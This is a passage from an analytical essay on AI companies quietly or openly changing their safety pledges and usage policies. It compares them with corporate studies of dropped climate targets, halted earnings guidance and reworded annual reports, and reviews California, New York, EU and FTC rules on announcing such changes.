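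An announcement does not prove that the stated reason is the real one. A company may give the most presentable of several motives, and readers are poor judges of whether it is sincere. Fritz cites research in which people distinguished lies from truth only 54% of the time, though he adds that such studies remove much of the context people normally rely on. He advises politicians not to announce a change of mind only in a written statement, because voters want to watch them explain it. Companies usually announce changes only in writing, where lawyers can review each sentence.

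Fritz also recommends a full explanation, since honest people tend to give more detail. Detail in a company announcement is useful mainly when readers can check it. For example, a company's claim that its tests produced unclear results is more credible if it publishes those results. A company can also announce a change to one promise and delete others without mentioning them, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its policy.

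How much credit a company deserves for announcing a change depends on whether people would have found out anyway. Suppose an announcement would bring ten units of bad publicity. Silence would bring none if nobody noticed the change and 15 if somebody did, ten for the change and five for hiding it. If the probability of discovery is d, silence would bring an average of 15d units, which is less than ten when d is below two thirds.

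| Probability of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cost of an announcement | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 10 | Silence |
| 67% | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 95% | 14.25 | 10 | Announcement |

If outsiders are 95% likely to notice a change to a pledge, both an honest company and one that cares only about its image will announce it, so the announcement reveals almost nothing about motive. Anthropic's widely known promise to pause was in this category. If the chance is only 20%, a company that cares only about its image will stay silent, so one that speaks up risks criticism it could probably have avoided. OpenAI's changelog entry on safety drills is a small example, since few outsiders were likely to notice that the drills were gone.

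Even then, the company may have had other reasons, such as a lawyer who insisted on the entry. A company can also build a reputation for candour with small admissions and rely on it when it has something larger to hide.

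## What happened when firms in other fields dropped promises quietly

The probabilities in the previous section were invented because AI companies have made too few documented policy changes for anyone to measure the real probabilities. Researchers in accounting and finance have studied larger samples, including companies whose climate targets vanished, companies that stopped forecasting their earnings, and companies that reworded their annual reports without pointing out the changes.

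### Climate targets due in 2020

Before 2020, many companies set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by that year and reported those targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes at 1,041 of these firms.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Firms | Share |
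|---|---|---|
| The firm reported meeting it | 633 | 61% |
| The firm reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| The researchers found no reported outcome | 320 | 31% |

The researchers call the last group "disappeared firms". Some had stopped reporting progress and others had moved their goals to later dates. Finnair did both, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2017 the airline announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels. In 2020, its financial statements left out that target and included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Finnair would have looked unusually ambitious to someone who read only the new statements.

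The researchers checked whether silent firms were hiding failures by examining 117 that had promised to cut their total emissions. They found that 63% would have missed their targets, while only 12% of the firms that reported an outcome had missed theirs. "You're only getting the ones that tell you their progress," Shirley Lu told Columbia News Service.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio from real firms. If the 63% holds for all 320 firms that went silent, about 202 missed their targets and 118 met them. Including the firms that reported, there were 290 misses and 751 successes. About 70% of the firms that missed went silent, compared with 16% of those that succeeded, so the ratio is about 4.4. Learning that a firm had gone silent should have raised a reader's estimate of the chance that it missed its target from 28% to 63%.

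That is a substantial change, but more than a third of the silent firms would have met their targets. The 117 firms may also differ from the other 203. The ratio concerns whether a firm missed its target, which is easier to establish than whether it wanted to hide the miss. Outsiders can't check individual cases because the researchers' agreement with CDP forbids naming the firms.

#### How the press, investors and raters reacted

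Firms that did report a missed target to CDP seldom drew attention to it elsewhere. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms. In these reports, 26 firms acknowledged falling short, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". The researchers found no press release about a missed target from any of the 88. Reporters covered three of the failures, all at firms that had acknowledged them in their own reports, and none of the disappeared targets.

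The outcomes had no measurable effect on share prices or trading volumes. Firms that missed their targets saw no significant worsening in media sentiment, shareholder proposals or environmental scores from rating agencies. Yet announcing a new target brought wide coverage and improved a firm's standing with those agencies.

With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. But if firms that admitted failure faced hardly any penalty, the study can't show that silence protected the others.

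### Google's net-zero page

Google's change to a sustainability page in 2025 attracted reporters' attention. Google removed a headline about its goal to "pursue net-zero emissions" by 2030 and renamed the page from "Operating sustainably" to "Our operations", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google quietly removes net-zero carbon goal from website*. The newspaper Canada's National Observer noticed first and used the site's history to trace the edits to late June, Notebookcheck reported.

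Press accounts disagree about the year Google's net-zero target lost its prominent place. Computing's *Google relegates net-zero pledge as AI energy demands surge* reports that the target was prominent until June 2024, but it also describes the pledge's position "five years on" from 2020, so 2024 looks like a mistake. Some coverage also confuses the net-zero goal with the chief executive's 2020 promise to run Google on carbon-free energy around the clock. The headline Google deleted was about the net-zero goal.

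Google kept the goal in an appendix to its latest environmental report. Evotek's *Google Adjusts Public Net-Zero Pledge Amid Surging AI Energy Demands* quotes a spokesperson, Genna Schnurbach, who pointed to that document and said that Google was "still committed to their ambition". Google's data centre page also still mentioned the 2030 aim, though Notebookcheck thought the new wording made it sound more like a "moonshot".

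The accounts mention no notice from Google when it changed the page, so this was a silent edit that Google explained later. It resembles Anthropic's deletion of its White House commitments, because both companies removed a pledge from a prominent page and then said they still honoured it. Google's readers were better off, since one of the company's own documents still included the goal and its date. Lu and colleagues would count the target as having disappeared only if Google reported no outcome after 2030. Their study would not detect a company that starts to play down a target five years before it is due.

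### Companies that stopped forecasting their earnings

Many American companies voluntarily publish guidance, a forecast of their earnings for the coming quarter, which investors find useful. In a comparison described by NYU Stern, guidance was more accurate than analysts' forecasts 70% of the time. A company can stop giving guidance with or without announcing it. Stopping ends a practice that people relied on, though it doesn't break a promise.

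In *Is silence golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2011) studied firms that stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance, both "announcers", which said publicly that they were stopping, and "quiet stoppers", which did not. Compared with firms that continued, the firms that stopped had performed worse, operated in more uncertain conditions and had fewer informed investors. The announcers either expected no good news to report or had long-term investors, which gave them less reason to publish quarterly forecasts.

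The share prices of firms that publicly gave up quarterly guidance fell over the three days around the announcement. An earlier draft, *Is Silence Golden?* (2006), puts the average fall at 4.8%. It covers 96 firms that made such announcements between October 2000 and January 2006, 24 of which kept an annual forecast. The researchers found the firms by searching press releases and conference call transcripts for phrases such as "no longer" and "discontinue" near words like "guidance".

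Firms that quietly stopped issuing forecasts have no comparable figure, because there is no announcement date to measure from. Investors learn of the change only as quarters pass without a forecast. Chen and colleagues found that the firms with the largest falls also performed worst afterwards, which suggests that investors were reacting mainly to what the decision implied about the business. A firm with equally poor prospects that stopped quietly would probably have disappointed investors later, when it published its results, so it did not necessarily avoid the 4.8% fall.

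#### Finding the quiet ones

*To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2008) looked for gaps in firms' earnings guidance, because a search for announcements would miss firms that stopped quietly. A firm counted as a stopper if it had given guidance in at least three of four consecutive quarters and then gave none in the next four. The paper found 222 stoppers between 2002 and early 2005, most of which had announced nothing, and compared them with 676 firms that continued giving guidance.

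Poor performance was the main reason for stopping. The stoppers' earnings had declined, they had often fallen short of analysts' forecasts, and their expected earnings were getting worse. This evidence is stronger than in the 2006 draft on announcers, where the share price was the only measure of performance that clearly mattered. But that doesn't prove that quiet stoppers were in worse shape than announcers. Houston and colleagues tested 208 stoppers and Chen and colleagues only 75, and weaker patterns are easier to detect in a larger sample.

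Companies that stopped quietly were followed by fewer analysts afterwards, while those that announced the change kept theirs. Analysts may lose interest in a company that stops without saying so, but the companies that made announcements may also have been stronger ones that analysts had better reasons to follow. Houston and colleagues warn that their tests show associations, not necessarily causes.

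Some companies said they were stopping quarterly forecasts to concentrate on the long term. If so, they should have invested more afterward, but Houston and colleagues found no appreciable rise in long-term investment, apart from tentative signs of more research spending in one subgroup. Companies had also said they would publish other information about their future. Chen and colleagues counted words in press releases and found more disclosure after the change, but Houston and colleagues found less when they coded the content of press releases, quarterly reports and conference calls. The second method is more convincing because a company can easily write longer press releases that give investors less information.

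By 2007, stopping quarterly guidance had a bad reputation because weak companies had done it. The US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to end such guidance altogether, urged a large group of successful companies to stop so that the decision would no longer look like a sign of trouble. Yet investors seem to have underreacted when companies gave no guidance. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* presents evidence that share prices do not fully reflect what a lack of guidance implies, which leaves companies under less pressure to provide it.

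### Reworded annual reports

Public companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They usually start from the previous report and change only what they need to. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) used this habit as a test, since a company that rewrites a passage may have had a reason.

They took all such reports from 1995 to 2014, measured how similar each was to the one before, and formed imaginary portfolios that bought shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and bet against those whose reports had changed most. The best version earned 1.88% a month more than ordinary market risks would explain, or over 22% a year. LeCompte, in *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, cites lower returns from a 2018 version of the paper, between 0.18% and 0.55% a month for four ways of measuring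 similarity.

Changes in annual reports also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. Cohen and colleagues found changes to passages about top executives, lawsuits and business risks especially informative.

Share prices did not move when companies filed the new wording, even though investors could read it that day. They moved only when the same information came out later through news, events or earnings. One likely reason is that annual reports had become so long. The average report in 2014 was more than six times as long as in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*. If professional investors with money at stake overlook such changes, customers who clicked past a usage policy are unlikely to notice them.

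Annual reports are an imperfect comparison for AI policies. A company that adds a lawsuit to its annual report discloses bad news even if it doesn't draw attention to it, while a company that deletes a ban on military work from its policy leaves nothing in the new text to show the change. Cohen and colleagues also compared companies that changed their text with companies that did not, so their results are about changing the text, not about failing to announce the change.

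Similarity measures are also a poor guide to which edits matter. One simple measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The invented two-sentence policy from the section on archives scores 85% (17 of 20 words) after its two small edits. With the same edits, a policy containing 2,000 distinct words would score over 99%, and a harmless reorganisation of the page could easily score lower.

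### What carries over to AI companies

The climate and earnings studies suggest that companies tend to go quiet when they have something disappointing to report. They are much weaker evidence that silence predicts worse conduct. The climate targets had already come due when firms stopped mentioning them, and in the earnings studies, the firms that went quiet had mostly performed badly beforehand. The study of annual reports covers later outcomes, but it doesn't separate silent changes from announced ones. A direct test would compare what two companies did after dropping the same promise, one openly and one silently.

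The studies also disagree about whether firms are punished for silence. Hardly anyone penalised firms for missing climate targets, whether or not the firms admitted it. Firms that stopped quietly lost analyst coverage. Companies that reworded their reports saw no reaction at first, but lost value when the facts emerged.

Edits to AI policies are harder to interpret than edits to annual reports. Executives sign annual reports, auditors check the accounts in them, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so a change of wording is likely to reflect a change in the business. No auditor checks a typical usage policy, and a company may rewrite it simply because the website has a new design.

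A dropped promise is easier to notice if it had a deadline. A missing quarterly forecast is obvious within months, and people are likely to ask in 2021 about a target for 2020. OpenAI's ban on military uses had no deadline, so there was no day on which anyone would routinely have asked about it. Some AI pledges have dates, such as those for Anthropic's Risk Reports and the safety frameworks promised at Seoul, so researchers could study these much as Lu and colleagues studied climate targets.

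Earnings and emissions can be measured in dollars and tonnes, but people can argue for years about whether a company has released a model "safely". There are also few AI companies. METR counted twelve with a published safety framework, while the climate study covered about 87 times as many firms.

### A comparable study of AI policy changes

Researchers could still build a useful dataset. Its basic unit should be the single pledge, because one revision can contain an open retreat and a silent one. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 would supply at least these two entries:

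| Item to record | Outside audits | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Old pledge | Independent third parties "will" audit test results | OpenAI assesses the risk under the framework |
| New text | Outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | The framework no longer covers it |
| The four questions (changed, named, retreat, reason) | Yes, no, no, no | Yes, yes, no, yes |
| Conduct to check a year later | Did outsiders evaluate each major new model? | Did OpenAI publish persuasion tests for new models? |

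The researchers would have to collect every version of a fixed list of documents, including versions that nobody complained about. If they began with news stories, they would find only the edits that reporters had noticed, just as a search of press releases finds only companies that announced their changes. They could adapt Houston and colleagues' rule and count a pledge as dropped if it appears in at least three of four quarterly snapshots and in none of the next four. That would exclude most failed captures and edits that the company soon reversed, but they would have to wait a year for each result.

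One group of coders should judge whether the new text is weaker without knowing what the company said about it, since people who know that an edit was silent may be more likely to call it a retreat. Another group should record the company's later conduct, also without knowing whether it announced the change. The researchers should list in advance the outcomes they will look for, such as a contract for work the old rule excluded or a release without a promised test, because otherwise they could find something that looks bad for almost any company.

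Researchers could then compare dropped pledges with similar ones that other companies kept, to see whether a weaker text goes with different conduct. They could also compare silent edits with announced reversals to see whether silence itself makes a difference, but only among pledges of similar importance. Companies have more reason to announce that they are dropping a famous promise, so an unadjusted comparison would confuse the effect of announcing the change with the effect of the promise's fame.

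The researchers won't be able to establish some outcomes, and they should report those as a separate group. In the climate study, leaving out the silent firms would have lowered the estimated failure rate from 28% to 12%.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If companies acted against the old pledge within a year after 40% of silent edits and 20% of announced reversals, researchers would need about 80 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 20 of each, they would expect such action after eight silent edits and four announced reversals, and a gap at least that wide would arise about 30% of the time even if silence made no difference. The true requirement is higher because edits by the same company reflect the same lawyers and habits, so they are not independent. Researchers could find enough cases by including dozens of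 smaller AI companies, but it would be harder to learn what those companies did after the edit.

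## Rules that require companies to announce changes

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell readers about a policy change. The main exception is changes to safety frameworks, where California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on how developers must account for them. These rules do not cover usage policies, principles pages or lists of commitments, where several of the silent edits took place.

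### Promises companies have made

Anthropic has made the most demanding voluntary promise to announce changes. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compares the 2023 and October 2024 versions of the policy. In 2023 the company wrote that any updates would be "noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented". In October 2024 it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". A single line saying that the policy had changed might have satisfied the first promise, but the second requires a list of the differences. Neither requires reasons or a minimum period of notice, so Anthropic could publish a change an hour before it takes effect.

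In December 2025, METR collected other developers' update clauses, most of which deal with how the company will review its framework internally.

| Company | What its framework provides for updates | Promise to tell the public what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, in a changelog |
| OpenAI | A review at least once a year, with an internal safety group examining proposed changes | None in the clause |
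| Google DeepMind | An update at least once a year, reviewed by corporate governance bodies | None in the clause |
| Meta | "We expect to update it in the future" | None in the clause |
| xAI | It "aims to keep the public informed" and intends to publish updates | An intention to publish updates, but not to list changes |

A company's promise to announce changes is a poor predictor of what it does. OpenAI published a changelog of twelve entries in April 2025 without having made such a promise, while Anthropic, which had made one, wrote only a few lines in its log about version 3.0.

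Outsiders can't enforce Anthropic's promise, but its employees have a way to raise complaints. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting violations of its safety framework. The policy also lets staff make informal inquiries, and an engineer who noticed an unlogged change could use it to raise the issue.

### California's thirty days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million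 in the previous year.

A company that does this tells readers that the document changed and why, which answers two of the four questions. The law does not expressly require the company to name what it dropped, admit that it weakened a commitment, or keep the old version online. If the invented company cut its thirty-day testing period, it would struggle to justify the cut without mentioning it. But it might try "We have updated our testing commitments in the light of experience", and the law sets no standard for how specific a justification must be.

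The duty also depends on whether a modification is "material", a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). The company therefore makes the first judgement, and companies tend to describe their own changes as small, as Anthropic did with its May 2025 footnote on insiders.

The California law also sets a generous deadline. It lets a developer change a rule first and explain the change later, whereas Anthropic has promised to update the public text before a new rule applies. Had the law applied to the footnote of 14 May 2025, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June to justify it, three weeks after it released Claude Opus 4 under the new wording.

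A separate clause may do more against partial acknowledgements. It bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company narrows its tests for biological weapons and writes "updated for clarity", the state could argue that the note is misleading. The clause exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It is less useful when a company deletes a sentence without comment, because there is no statement to challenge. The state would then have to show that the deletion was material and that the company did not justify it.

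Companies may redact parts of a published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike deletions, redactions are therefore visible in the published text.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, argued that this does little to deter companies this large. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at almost $20 billion, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

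The same penalty applies when a company fails to follow its own framework. The framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, so if a company included Anthropic's changelog promise there, the Attorney General could enforce that promise.

Employees can help detect violations by reporting them, but the law's special protections against retaliation cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff, probably including whoever edits the website, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and employee reports, but the law doesn't require it to summarize changes to frameworks. Outsiders will still need old copies of a company's framework to check whether it justified every change.

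### New York's version

New York adopted almost the same wording. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification "within thirty days". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

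California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of ten subjects, such as the use of outside evaluators, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. This difference could matter for silent edits, because the more a company has to write down, the more often a change in its practice will require it to change the text and justify the change.

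New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to specify which modifications are material.

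A federal challenge could still overturn both laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House also recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

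### A European changelog that the public may not see

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it, but its wording on changes, which METR quotes, is the strictest of the three. For "any update" to its framework, a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. This applies whether or not the company considers the update material, so a one-word change to a footnote would need an entry. An entry that explains "how" the framework changed should also name anything the company removed.

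The changelog goes first to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Signatories must give it the unredacted framework, and any updates, within five business days of confirming them. But they have to publish a summary of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive details. A company could therefore describe a reversal fully to the AI Office but leave it out of the summary its customers read. For those customers, that would still be a silent edit, although the regulator could object.

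### The FTC's warning about changed terms

American companies have to consider the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when they change their privacy policies or terms of service. The full title of the FTC's blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warns that quietly changing terms of service "could be unfair or deceptive". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024) explains that a company may break the law if it adopts looser data practices and tells consumers only through a retroactive amendment to its terms. The FTC was addressing companies that had promised to protect users' data and now wanted to train AI on it. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, it wrote that a firm that "reneges on its user privacy commitments" risks breaking the law.

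A blog post creates no new duty, and Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) treats this one as a reminder of existing rules. The FTC had already applied those rules to companies that changed their policies. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. The company had collected customers' details under a promise not to share them, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new policy to data it had already collected. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against the genetic testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene.

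In both cases, customers had handed over information while the earlier promise was in force, and they couldn't take it back when the promise changed. Most AI pledges don't create this problem. OpenAI's ban on military uses, for example, didn't lead people who used ChatGPT in 2023 to hand over anything that the company later used against them, and they could stop using the product once they learned of the change. The law against deceptive practices isn't limited to privacy, so the FTC could in principle act over a safety promise that misled customers, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to their decisions.

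### Which known edits would have required notice?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made their best-known edits between January 2024 and May 2025, before the state laws or the EU Code existed. Applying the current rules to those edits shows how much the rules cover.

| Edit | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military uses | No notice | No notice |
| Google drops its list of excluded applications | No notice | No notice |
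| Anthropic removes White House commitments from a web page | No notice | No notice |
| OpenAI makes outside audits optional | A justification, if the change is material | A changelog entry |
| OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | Doubtful | A changelog entry |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | A justification, if the change is material and in the document the law covers | A changelog entry, if the text is part of its framework under the Code |

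The state laws exclude the first three edits because the laws define a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. A usage policy or a principles page does not meet that definition. The military ban also falls outside the laws because they do not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk.

The laws could still make deleted usage bans easier to find. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. If the company copies its rules into each report, the reports become a dated record, and readers can compare them to see which bans have been removed. If it only links to its usage policy, readers who follow the link later will see the policy as it stands then, not as it stood when the report was published.

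The California and New York laws may not cover persuasion, because they define catastrophic risk narrowly and do not list swinging an election among the dangers. OpenAI could argue that its section on persuasion was never part of the framework the law requires, so it could remove it without a justification. The laws much more clearly cover outside audits and protection against insiders, because both name these as subjects that a framework must address.

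### Anthropic's two documents

It is unclear whether the state laws apply to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the California law took effect. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She thinks Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, used the document to commit to as little as possible, and she expects other companies to do the same.

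Anthropic says its compliance framework covers what the law requires, while its voluntary policy describes what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that goes further than the law or differs from it. This division is reasonable in principle, because a company that can be fined for failing to follow its own framework has good reason to keep experimental goals out of it. The company might not publish such goals at all if every one became a legal duty.

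The division has a drawback for readers who want notice of changes, though. The detailed promises, including the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, are in the document that it can revise without being legally required to give reasons. Anthropic published its reasons for that change anyway, but an auditor who checked only the compliance framework would have missed it.

The state could dispute this division. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic published a misleading changelog for its voluntary policy, the policy's voluntary status would not be a complete defence.

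In its log of changes to its voluntary policy, Anthropic explained the clarifications in version 3.1 but gave no reason for the changes in version 3.2. Version 3.2 made the policy stricter, but the state laws require a justification for any material change, whether it tightens or loosens a policy.

### Do notice duties make pledges vaguer?

A company can avoid having to announce changes by making vaguer promises. If its page promises testers "adequate time", it can give them ten days instead of thirty without editing the page, so no rule on modifications applies. It would have to edit the page first if it had promised "at least thirty days". A strict duty to announce changes therefore puts companies that make more specific promises at a disadvantage.

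Specific promises also have drawbacks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first criticised the company for replacing particular security measures with general aims. Its author later changed his mind because nobody yet knew which measures would work best, and a company bound to the wrong ones would waste resources. He thought general commitments were better, but added that strong versions of them require outside auditing. Holden Karnofsky has said he would have pushed for a less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had foreseen the reaction to later changes, which also supports the objection.

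But the objection is stronger against fines for breaking a pledge than against a duty to announce changes to it. Publishing a justification takes little effort, while being held to a promise that has become impractical may be very burdensome. The state laws impose both the duty and the fines, and the fines are the more likely reason for Anthropic to write a thin compliance document. A rule that required notice of changes to voluntary policies, without penalising companies for what the policies contain, would give them less reason to be vague. They would still have some reason, because a specific retreat attracts worse headlines than a vague one.

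Lawmakers can also limit vagueness by requiring detail, as New York does. Gallagher wants minimum standards for what a framework must contain. She reports that Dean Ball considers the lack of prescription in California's law arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Both positions are compatible with requiring companies to show readers what they changed.

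#### Redlines and comment periods

The simplest such rule would require a redline with every new version. Nobody would have to decide whether a change was material, and the company would have no opportunity to describe it favourably. Anthropic already publishes redlines for its smaller revisions, so producing them evidently takes little effort. For a complete rewrite, where a redline is nearly useless, the rule could require a table that lists each old promise and the clause that replaces it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to state which clause, if any, replaced its promise on outside audits.

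A comment period would go further by requiring companies to publish a weaker policy weeks before it takes effect. With a thirty-day period, Anthropic's footnote of 14 May 2025 would have applied from 13 June. The company would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old security standard, delay it by 22 days, or admit that it could not meet the standard. Any of these would have answered Greenblatt's question about whether it had complied. Critics could also have argued about the exclusion while it was still a proposal.

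Companies already give customers this kind of advance notice. Anthropic announced its November 2026 usage policy 35 days before it took effect. Customers need that time to adapt their products. Readers of a safety framework usually have nothing to adapt, so the case for a delay depends on how useful their objections would be.

The value of a comment period has to be weighed against the harm of waiting. A company that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its rules the same day, so the comment period should apply only to changes that weaken them. Somebody then has to decide which changes do, and a company in a hurry will be inclined to call its revision a clarification. Regulators could let it proceed and penalise it later if that description was unreasonable, much as California already does with misleading statements.
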